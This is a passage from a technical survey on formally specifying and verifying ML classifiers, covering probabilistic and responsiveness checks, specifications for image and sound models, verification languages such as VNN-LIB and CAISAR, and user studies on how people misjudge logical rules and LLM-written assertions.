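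If debt is uniform from 0 to 50 and both incomes are uniform from 0 to 100, each of these two pieces has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so 30% of draws violate monotonicity. If only 2% of applicants have a debt of at least 20, the total falls to 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% for the same model.

The violation rate also depends on how the incomes are drawn. Suppose the lower income is uniform from 0 to 95 and the higher one is always 5 more. Only about 5% of these raises cross 50, so the violation rate is 3.2% with the original debts and 0.1% with the lower ones. All four rates are correct, but each is for a different distribution of inputs.

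A probability can also be useful when a yes-or-no property is impossible to satisfy, as with global robustness on a continuous domain. If a model approves incomes above 50 and income may change by up to 2, the decision can change only for incomes between about 48 and 52. If incomes are uniformly distributed from 0 to 100, the model is robust with a probability of about 96%.

The calculation can be exact if the density is piecewise polynomial. For other densities, such as bell curves, the program may have to estimate the result by random sampling, with a statistical guarantee. The method covers neural networks and random forests, but Morettin and colleagues describe their verifier as a prototype and say that large models remain a challenge.

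The distribution can itself be learned from data. This makes the result more realistic, but it can bring back a weakness of accuracy as a measure. A distribution learned from the pneumonia records might give normal heart rates almost no weight, so a violation there would barely affect the result. According to Morettin and colleagues, setting k to 1 gives ordinary verification. Even then, a violation does not count if the distribution gives it zero probability.

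### Responsiveness

An applicant may care more about their own chances of changing a decision than about the whole population. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) defines the responsiveness of a prediction as the probability that a random feasible change produces a chosen result, such as approval. The user specifies which features can change, in which direction, and what else changes as a consequence. For example, someone who posts more often may also post more links.

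The program draws random changes, runs the model on each and counts how often the result occurs. It needs no access to the model's internal structure, so it works for any classifier. By default, every feasible change is equally likely.

Suppose a tester wants to show that fewer than 10% of changes would reverse a refusal. If at least 10% would, the chance that 29 random changes all fail to reverse it is at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So if all 29 fail, the tester can conclude that fewer than 10% would succeed, at the usual 5% error level. A limit of 1% requires 299 failures in a row. On the German credit data, where the researchers could calculate the true values, 30 samples gave an average error of 4.4%. With that many samples, the test detected 88% of the unresponsive predictions, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases.

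Cheon and colleagues then trained models to predict rearrest from records of 29,400 people released in New York State. They treated reductions in prior arrests and increases in programme participation as feasible, but not changes to age or other personal features. They report that 17.3% of those predicted to reoffend had fixed predictions, meaning that fewer than 1% of the feasible changes would alter the result. But they also report that 5,084 people had fixed predictions, which is 17.3% of the whole dataset, so the share among those predicted to reoffend is probably higher.

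When the researchers let age at release or the drug-abuse feature vary, most of these predictions were no longer fixed. The model therefore relied heavily on features that clearing a criminal record would not change. However, the test is statistical, so it can call a prediction fixed even when one of 200 equally likely changes, and only that one, would alter it, such as a completely clean record.

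The result also depends on how accurately the user describes the possible changes. In a test with 901 models for detecting Twitter bots, the most accurate model had an AUC of 0.763, but bots could evade 60% of its detections. Using a simplified description of what bots can change, the researchers selected a model with an AUC of 0.754 and an apparent evasion rate of 0%, but that model's rate was 57.1% under the full description. Using the full description, they selected a model with an AUC of 0.727 and an evasion rate of 9.9%. Using only features that bots cannot change reduced the AUC to 0.570.

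### Different measures of the same fault

The table applies each method to the loan model, with income as the feature that changes. Income is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100 and debt from 0 to 50. The margin calculation assumes that the logistic function turns the score into a probability.

| Method | Quantity | Loan model | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity check | whether any violation exists | fails | proof |
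| Ahmad and colleagues | largest margin p at which the class changes | 0.12 | "pass" is a proof; counterexamples are subject to rounding |
| Zhao and colleagues | share of applicants whose class can change | 60% | proof, or proven bounds if stopped early |
| Naik and colleagues | regions where the score can change by more than 0.9 | 4 of 4 | statistical estimate |
| Morettin and colleagues | probability that a random pair violates monotonicity | 30% | exact or estimated, depending on the distribution |
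| Cheon and colleagues | probability that a random income reverses the refusal of an applicant with income 70 and debt 25 | 50% | statistical estimate |

The 60% figure is twice the 30% figure because every applicant with a debt of at least 20 has some income that would reverse the decision, but a random income reverses it only half the time. The count of four regions does not distinguish sensible effects from harmful ones, so it includes the two low-debt regions, where a higher income raises the score by 1, as it should.

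Only a proof can show that a model has no violations. If 1,000 random draws from a fixed distribution contain none, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.3%. The rate may still be above zero, because test points can miss a narrow violation, as Kumar's did.

### When one violation is enough

For some rules, the number of violations matters little. Even if a model handles 99.99% of vehicles correctly, a smuggler needs only one vehicle that hides a radiation source. Morettin and colleagues similarly accept high-probability guarantees against random noise but not against a rational attacker.

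A low violation rate can also be misleading when there is no attacker. Patients with extremely low blood oxygen are rare, so a monitor that ignored all of them could still satisfy its alert rule for nearly all patients. Measuring the rate only among patients who meet the rule's condition would reveal this failure. But that rate could still be low if the monitor failed only on a rare type of patient within that group.

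A global verdict also does not depend on a choice of distribution. The lender in the loan example could report a violation rate of 1% or 30%, depending on the debts it assumes applicants have. If a recession pushed many more applicants above a debt of 20, the actual rate could rise from 1% to 30% without any change to the model, but the verdict would still be "fails". To reach that verdict, the lender has to decide which applicants are possible, but not how common they are.

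This argument applies only to violations that can occur. A violation involving a husband who has never married is no reason to reject a model, and neither is one involving a digit that people would also read as a 6. The argument is also weaker for properties that nearly every useful model violates somewhere, such as strict individual fairness. For these, a count can at least show which model is less unfair. But if a hospital requires an alert for every patient with blood oxygen of at most 75%, one possible patient for whom the model raises no alert is enough to reject it, and the count only helps plan the repair.

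## Specifications for image and sound classifiers

A hospital can require an alert when blood oxygen is at most 75% because blood oxygen is one of the model's features. An image classifier's features are the brightness values of individual pixels, and nobody has an expectation about a single pixel. A stop sign can appear anywhere in a picture, at any size and angle, so the same pixel may be part of the sign in one picture and part of the sky in another. Sound recordings have the same problem because a siren can start at any moment.

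*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) takes this objection further. A pixel-level rule that a car must slow down at a stop sign would have to describe every possible stop sign. Anyone who could write that description could turn it into a detection program and would not need machine learning.

Developers can check local robustness for any picture without defining the objects in it. But most people's expectations are about objects, and several groups have looked for ways to check those expectations too.

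### From a sentence to a query

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, describe a system that turns requirements in ordinary language into queries for existing verification tools. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the sentence and picks out the object or feature it concerns and the change to make.
2. A detector finds the object in one given input.
3. The user confirms the location. If the user rejects it, the verdict is "unknown".
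4. A program writes the query, and an unmodified verification tool checks it.

One of their requirements for a loan model is "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50." For data in tables, the second step only looks up the column for age, here x₃. The translation limits age to at most 50 and requires the decision to stay the same. For a given applicant x, with the other features fixed, the query is:

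for every x′ with x′₃ ≤ 50 and all other features equal to those of x: f(x′) = f(x)

The query is close to the sentence but not equivalent to it. The query includes applicants who are exactly 50, and it covers variants of one applicant, while the sentence sounds like a rule for everybody. If the given applicant is 60, the query also compares a 60-year-old with younger people, which the sentence does not require.

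The experiments used an easier translation task, in which the language model had to choose one of seven features and one of three actions (increase, decrease or change). For "Could I get the loan if I had fewer dependents?", the right answer is the number of dependents and "decrease". This format cannot express a numeric limit such as 50.

For images, the example is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." The language model returns "bird beak" and "occlude", and the detector draws a rectangle around the beak in the given picture x. The query is then a local property:

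for every x′ that differs from x only by masking inside the rectangle: f(x′) = f(x)

The query leaves out the word "correctly" and requires only that the predicted class stay the same, even if it was wrong to begin with. The bird classifier in the experiments was 74.6% accurate, so for about a quarter of pictures, a pass would mean that the classifier makes the same mistake with and without the beak. Where the correct species is known, adding it to the query would solve this problem.

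The paper also describes how the system would handle sound. To check that a network still detects an emergency siren when drilling noise gets louder, the system would use a detector to find the time interval with the drilling, and the query would let the volume rise there. Elboher and colleagues did not implement this version.

They tested the first two steps on German credit data and bird photographs, and judged the results themselves. Two language models identified the right object or feature in 85% to 98% of cases and the right action in 95% to 100%. The detector that finds the object in the picture did much worse, succeeding in 55% of cases with its best setting and 23% with its worst. At least one of the four settings found the object in 83% of cases, but someone has to look at the picture to know which one. The paper does not give the number of test requirements, but all its percentages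 are consistent with a sample of 40.

The researchers considered a user study beyond the scope of the work, so their claim that the translations closely follow what users intend rests on their own reading of the sentences. They also do not report how many queries a verification tool settled. In the one complete run they show, the tool found that partly covering some purple plants in a photograph could change a bird classifier's prediction. This is a useful discovery, and a person could hardly have written that query by hand.

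Elboher and colleagues add that their system keeps the soundness of the existing tools. This is true of the query, but if the query uses the wrong rectangle, the resulting proof is not about the beak. The main protection against this error is the user's approval in the third step, which requires the user to look at every picture separately.

### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues use a second neural network to define the concept inside the formula. With f as the network that controls the car and g as a separately trained stop-sign detector, the rule is:

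for every image x: if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "slow down"

The rule is short, readable and global. The solver receives the constraints for both networks, with the same image as input, and searches for an image that g accepts but for which f does not slow down.

A proof of this rule covers only the signs that g recognises. If g misses signs that are partly covered in snow, the car can drive past them without breaking the rule. If g mistakes a red balloon for a sign, a car that rightly drives on counts as breaking the rule. The most dangerous case is when both networks miss a sign, because the solver will not report it. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data and preferably giving it a different design. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference detectors.

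Their experiments used a simpler rule, which was that the classifier must choose a class whenever the detector for that class accepts the image. The images were handwritten digits and ten types of traffic sign, with the traffic-sign images reduced to 16 × 16 pixels. Each network had three hidden layers of 5 to 12 units. All the traffic-sign classifiers passed, but none of the digit classifiers did. One of the digit checks timed out, and all the others found counterexamples.

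The traffic-sign result is surprising because the rule covers every possible image, including random noise, on which two separately trained networks would not be expected to agree. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution is responsible. It is also possible that the detectors never accept any image, which would make the rule vacuously true, as may also be the case for the aircraft network if its confidence never reaches the threshold. The paper does not report the detectors' accuracy, but finding one accepted image for each detector would rule this out.

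The failures on digits are also hard to interpret. The solver looks for any image on which the two networks disagree, and the error may be in the detector. A person has to look at each counterexample to decide which network is wrong.

A second network can also keep the search for counterexamples close to real data. An autoencoder, for example, learns to reproduce its input and usually succeeds only with images similar to its training data. Xie and colleagues required high confidence from digit classifiers only on images that an autoencoder reproduced closely. The classifiers still failed, but the counterexamples shown in the paper are more meaningful. Without this condition, the researchers could not find any that looked close to the original data. Gisolfi's boxes around training examples serve the same purpose for data in tables.

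Xie and colleagues describe this rule as requiring correct classification with high confidence. Like the beak query, however, the formula doesn't include the correct label, so a confident misclassification also satisfies it.

### Rules about named concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, check whether a classifier reaches its answer for sensible reasons. One of their rules is that a picture classified as a truck should show wheels more strongly than ears:

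if f(x) = truck, then strength(wheels, x) > strength(ears, x)

The strengths come from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns a picture or a text into a list of 512 numbers. It gives similar lists to a picture and a caption that fits it. To measure how strongly a picture shows metal, for example, the researchers compare the picture's list with the average list for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

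The classifier under test, a ResNet18 network, also reduces each picture to 512 numbers before it chooses a class. Mangal and colleagues fitted a linear formula that converts these numbers into CLIP's. The solver can then search over the 512 numbers instead of the pixels, and it only has to analyze the network's last layer. Each check took a few seconds at most, although the network is far larger than those of Xie and colleagues.

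People had labelled the pictures with 18 attributes, and the researchers derived the rules from these labels. An attribute counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the pictures in that class have it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 rules. The ten classes have 522 rules in total.

The truck rules held for most test pictures, except those involving text. Proving them was harder. For each class, the researchers took the lowest and highest values of each of the 512 numbers among the pictures that the network assigned to that class, and let the solver combine values freely within these ranges. They then tried narrower ranges and concluded that the rules hold only in small regions, much like local robustness. Every rule held in three regions, but each contained only a single point.

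Many combinations of 512 values probably don't correspond to any picture, and Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to such noise. Their counterexamples are also lists of numbers rather than pictures, so a person cannot look at one and judge whether it matters.

A proof also depends on how CLIP represents wheels and on the conversion between the two models. On test pictures, the conversion accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers. In one case, the classifier labelled a plane as a ship. CLIP labelled the plane correctly from the picture itself, but chose "ship" when given the converted numbers. A proof about the converted numbers may therefore not hold for the numbers CLIP computes directly from the picture.

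### Relations between inputs

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) uses rules that compare a model's outputs on related inputs, so the rules don't have to define the objects being classified. For handwritten digits, a network that recognises a blurred digit must also recognise the sharp original. A program can blur the image without a definition of any digit. The rule for spoken commands is similar, but uses white noise added to the recording instead of blur.

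Such rules extend monotonicity to changes that affect nearly every feature at once. Some can be checked without correct labels. For example, if a program adds the complaints from one hotel review to another, the second review's predicted sentiment must not become more positive, whatever its true sentiment is. The blur and noise rules require labels because "recognises" means that the prediction matches the label in the dataset.

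The specification language NOMOS can also relate more than two runs of a model. In a moon-landing game, a lower surface gives the lander more time, so it should not reduce the number of successful landings. Landings depend partly on chance, so the test runs ten games with each surface, using the same random events for both.

A program draws examples, usually from the test set, makes the specified change, runs the model on each version and compares the outputs. With 5,000 tests per rule and model, Christakis and colleagues found violations of 26 of their 32 rules. Some of the results, averaged over ten repetitions, were:

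| Model | Accuracy | Rule | Different violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98% | sharpening a recognised digit | 16 |
| Spoken commands | 84% | removing noise from a recognised command | 14 |
| Hotel reviews | 82% | adding complaints | 795 |
| Hotel reviews | 82% | adding praise | 876 |

For four of the six rules without violations, the features involved hardly ever affected the predictions. The tests also do not prove that any of the six rules holds, and Christakis and colleagues leave proofs to future work. Finding violations was enough for their purpose. In the moon-landing game, training from situations that had produced violations led to fewer violations in eight of ten runs.

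These rules work only if the change has the assumed effect. A guest might write "Nothing, we loved it" in the section for complaints. Adding this text to another review could reasonably make the prediction more positive, but the program would count that as a violation. A developer would have to read some of the 795 violations to estimate how many are of this kind.

### What verification languages can express

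Even a precise rule has to reach the verification tool in a language that the tool accepts. The usual one for neural networks is VNN-LIB, which tools also use in an annual competition. According to Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, its designers had local robustness in mind, because that was what most researchers were checking. A query in the first version gives a lower and an upper bound for each input of one network, and conditions on the outputs:

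for every x: if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every feature i, then the outputs of f(x) satisfy the stated limits and comparisons

Local robustness fits this form exactly. Each pixel is bounded by its value in the given picture plus or minus ε, and the output condition is that the original class still has the highest score. The beak query also fits, with fixed values outside the rectangle and wide bounds inside it. However, a query about a picture of a digit needs 784 pairs of bounds, which is more than a person would want to read.

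The form cannot include a second network, a second run of the same network or a calculation on the inputs. That excludes the stop-sign rule and every two-input property, unless someone first merges the networks into one. Xie and colleagues had to extend the solver Marabou to accept several networks.

CAISAR does the merging automatically. Its users write rules in a richer language that can name several networks, pass the output of one to another and include arithmetic. CAISAR builds whatever VNN-LIB cannot express into a new, larger network, and sends that network to existing tools. One example requires two networks with five inputs to give nearly the same output, which is useful for comparing a network with a compressed copy:

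for every x with all five inputs between 0 and 1: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ 0.125

The richer language also lets people write rules in familiar units. Engineers usually rescale inputs before a network receives them, so an ordinary query about an aircraft contains rescaled distances and speeds that a pilot would not recognise. In CAISAR, people can write the rule with the original values and include the rescaling as a formula.

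This convenience makes the checks harder. Alberti and colleagues tested ten properties of the aircraft network ACAS Xu. The tool PyRAT proved six in the ordinary form but only two with the rescaling included, and timed out on the rest. Another tool reported counterexamples to four properties that hold, one of them in the ordinary form. Running each counterexample through the original network, as Kumar did, would expose such errors. Every tool timed out on the comparison of two networks.

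A new version of the standard, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), removes some of the need for merging. Its queries can name several networks, declare two of them identical and refer to values in hidden layers. After merging, a solver has no record that two parts are copies of the same network, so it cannot reuse its calculations for one copy on the other. The tool also checks a different file from the one that people deploy. With the new version, a developer could write the stop-sign rule directly for the two original networks, but a proof would still cover only the signs that the detector recognises.

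## Experiments and interviews on how people use specifications

A solver can prove that a model obeys a property, but people have to decide whether it is the right property. Researchers often assume that people can judge this because logical formulas are short and have an exact meaning. For example, Calzavara and colleagues called their fairness formulas understandable without asking any experts.

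In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence that people can interpret formulas in temporal logic, which describe how a system must behave over time. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could, but none reported a test with anyone other than its authors. The three researchers therefore ran their own experiment.

### Judging rules for a simulated robot

Most of the 62 participants were volunteers from the general public, and a few came from research groups that work with formal logic. They judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red opponents that never moved. Each question showed a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team's movements, and participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win.

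The rules used signal temporal logic (STL). In this notation, G[a,b] means that a condition holds at every step from a to b, and F[a,b] means that it holds at least once in that period. Suppose a robot must bring a flag home within 30 steps and never be next to an opponent. Someone might write these rules:

- G[0,20]: the robot is not next to an opponent
- F[0,30]: the flag is home

A robot that passes next to an opponent at step 25 and brings the flag home at step 28 follows both rules and still loses. The rule set is therefore invalid, even though both rules sound right, and a reader can only discover this by thinking of such a plan.

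Participants chose between three answers: the rules are valid, they are invalid because no plan can follow them, or they are invalid because some plan follows them and loses. Each participant answered 30 questions, drawn at random from 60, after practice questions with feedback. The rules appeared in one of three formats:

- the original formula
- English text, with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented
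- a decision tree with the conditions as its questions

On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have given 33%, but half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given about 50%.

Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so their preference was a poor guide to how well they understood the rules. The length and nesting of the rules had no significant effect either, though Siu told MIT News (2023) that no rule set was longer than a paragraph and that rules for real systems are much longer.

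Participants' familiarity with formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such specifications, correlated weakly with their scores (0.28). The 13 participants who knew these methods were very confident whether their answers were right or wrong. Siu pointed out that even specialists rarely practise this kind of check.

### Approving faulty rules

Participants were more often right than wrong when the rules were valid, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan, without considering all the other plans the rules allowed.

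This bias is a serious problem for safety checks, because their purpose is to find faulty rules. If most rules are correct, a reviewer who approves most of what he sees can score well overall and still miss the few faulty ones.

Earlier studies tested only people with some training in formal logic. In one, students on a specification course recognised the notation of the language Z more reliably than they interpreted it. They correctly recognised 89% of symbols, but correctly interpreted only 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which people who knew temporal logic judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better, perhaps partly because they had only two possible answers and did not have to consider every possible sequence. But they too had more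 trouble with sequences that violated the formula.

### Drawing routes before answering

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether active learning would help. In education, active learning means that students do something with the material instead of only reading it. In the new game, a single robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rule sets, all shown as formulas, as "valid" or "invalid".

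One group only judged the rules. The other two also had to draw routes for the robot: three that followed the rules and won before answering "valid", or one that followed the rules and lost before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program rejected any route that broke the rules.

| Group | Participants | Gave up | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 min |
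| Drew routes without feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 min |
| Drew routes with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 min |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, while guessing would give 50%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken. The accuracies and times exclude participants who gave up, and the table omits four people who thought aloud during the task.

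With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The figures are compatible with drawing routes with feedback having any effect from a loss of roughly 6 points to a gain of roughly 16. The scoring also put the feedback group at a slight disadvantage. Its members could give up on a question after three rejected routes and guess, but Hurley and colleagues counted all such guesses as wrong. The experiment lasted only one session, while most evidence for active learning comes from courses lasting a semester or more.

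Feedback may have made the task less frustrating. Of the 14 participants who later described confusion or frustration, eight had drawn routes without feedback, and only one had received feedback.

The 65% is not evidence that people had become better at this task since 2023, because the game and the rules were different and participants had two possible answers instead of three. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect this time, but only seven of Hurley and colleagues' participants rated themselves as familiar.

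Accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the rules were valid, so the affirmation bias did not clearly reappear. The design may have reduced the bias, because two of the groups had to draw three routes to approve a rule set but only one to reject it.

The routes also show that someone can understand the rules and still misjudge whether a rule set is valid. When a rule set was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that followed the rules than those who correctly rejected it. Those who approved it had found real winning routes but overlooked the losing ones. Some of those who rejected it had offered as proof a route that the rules did not allow.

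One participant had a better method, which was to imagine a robot trying to get caught. If the robot could not get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. A solver searches for a violation in much the same way.

### Programmers and faulty assertions

A more recent experiment used rules that did not involve a sequence of events. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a description and an assertion. Each assertion, written by a language model, expressed in code a condition on the function's input and output that a program can check automatically. Participants had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

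Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Programming experience did not predict accuracy.

The hardest error to notice was in an assertion about a function that returns the elements two lists share, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the faulty assertion kept duplicates from the first list and so required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. For a function about matching parentheses, by contrast, 82% rejected the faulty assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one.

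Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Some left out part of what the assertion required. With these incomplete explanations, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% without any explanation, although that difference may be due to chance. They were also significantly more confident than participants without an explanation. Systems that translate ordinary language into queries, such as that of Elboher and colleagues, could mislead users in the same way, because people may not notice when an easily read sentence differs from the formula.

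Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. Most of those who rejected an assertion worked through a counterexample, but usually only after they suspected an error. People who don't suspect an error may never look for a counterexample.

### From robot rules to classifier properties

No published experiment appears to have tested people on logical properties of classifiers, such as monotonicity. In the closest study, *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) used an online survey to measure whether the public understands three definitions of fairness. All three are forms of group fairness, which compares results across groups and does not constrain the classifier's output on every possible input.

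Participants in the robot study had to work out every plan that the rules allowed. Someone who reads a classifier property has an easier task in this respect, because a solver works out whether a model can break the property. The 45% and 65% figures therefore do not estimate how often people would misjudge a rule such as "more income never hurts".

The reader still has to judge whether the property is the right one, and a solver cannot help with this if nobody has written down what people want. Unlike the aim in the robot experiments, a bank's idea of fair lending is neither simple nor exact.

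The loan model from the first section shows how an affirmation bias could matter here. Suppose a bank wants to check that more income never hurts, but someone writes:

for every x and x′ in D: if income(x) ≤ income(x′) and debt(x) = debt(x′) < 20, then s(x) ≤ s(x′)

The solver correctly reports that this property holds, so there is no counterexample to make anyone suspicious. A manager who overlooks "< 20" might conclude that the model is safe, although it refuses applicants with high incomes and high debts.

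Approving a property that is too weak is more dangerous than approving one that is too strict, because an overly strict property is easier to catch. If the formula left out the condition on debt, as Boetius and Leue's definition of monotonicity left out the other features, the solver would find a violation. It might return two applicants with an income of 30, one with a debt of 10 and a score of 2 and the other with a debt of 30 and a score of 0.5. A reader would probably notice that the formula should not have compared them.

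Examples might help with weak properties too. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which is right, or adding examples of the behaviour a specification allows. Hurley and colleagues suggest that programs could generate examples that only just satisfy the rules. For the faulty loan property, a program could show pairs of applicants the property does not cover, such as two people with a debt of 25. Neither group tested these ideas. Hurley and colleagues did have participants draw examples in their experiment, which did not clearly help. A program might choose more revealing ones.

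There is also some evidence that untrained people can read logical rules when the task is easier. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a system that lets people search for particular behaviour of a driving program with queries in temporal logic. It reports encouraging results from participants without training in logic, who could write such queries and understand what the queries returned, although some ignored the constraints on what happened between the start and the end of a scene. The manager in the loan example also misses a constraint. Understanding what a query describes is easier than judging whether a rule excludes every bad outcome.

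### What working teams check

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups about how teams monitor models already in use. The groups were held at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. The 37 participants were 17 data scientists, 15 machine-learning engineers, three platform engineers and two business stakeholders.

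In two of the seven sessions, teams reported that they had turned knowledge of their field into assertions. These were of two kinds:

- a feature must stay within a sensible range, such as a customer age between 0 and 120
- the share of positive predictions must stay near its usual level, so a jump from 5% to 20% raises an alarm

Both are useful, but neither requires a solver or specifies how the model must treat a particular kind of customer. The first concerns the data and the second a total, so a model can pass a check for 5% refusals even if it refuses the wrong applicants.

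In five sessions, teams relied at least partly on unwritten knowledge. Analysts or product teams noticed strange results and complained, and one participant called their colleagues "our monitoring tool."

Teams in two sessions wanted to go further and write conditional rules for how a model should behave in particular situations. Such rules would resemble the compound properties that Kumar and Gisolfi checked. It is difficult to get the knowledge from the people who have it and to decide which rules are worth writing, since nobody can cover every case.

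People also disagreed about what "correct" means. Some data scientists considered a model correct if its predictions matched the real frequency of an event. Business staff could instead expect a certain number of actions, such as flagging customers for review. A team would have to settle this before writing a specification.

Checking the model alone may not be enough either. One participant estimated that their organisation had about a hundred times as many hand-written decision rules as models. These rules help turn a model's score into an action, so a customer could be refused after a raise even if the model's score is provably monotone in income. In another session, a participant described changes to such rules that were technically valid but led to the wrong action. To guarantee a property of the final decision, a team would have to check the rules together with the model.

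Leest and colleagues studied models in operation, so the teams may have run other checks before release. The researchers also relied on participants' accounts and did not inspect the monitoring systems. But *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) found a similar pattern at an earlier stage. Developers often build models in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, but few of them use assertions there. The study suggests that they lack suitable tools and knowledge of testing.

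Software can write some of these checks for developers. In a small user study reported in *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025), developers wrote assertions about data, a model and its performance, then compared them with automatically generated ones. They took an average of 7.9 minutes to write their own and rated the generated ones as very useful. That rating does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong assertion. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers missed about half of the wrong assertions.
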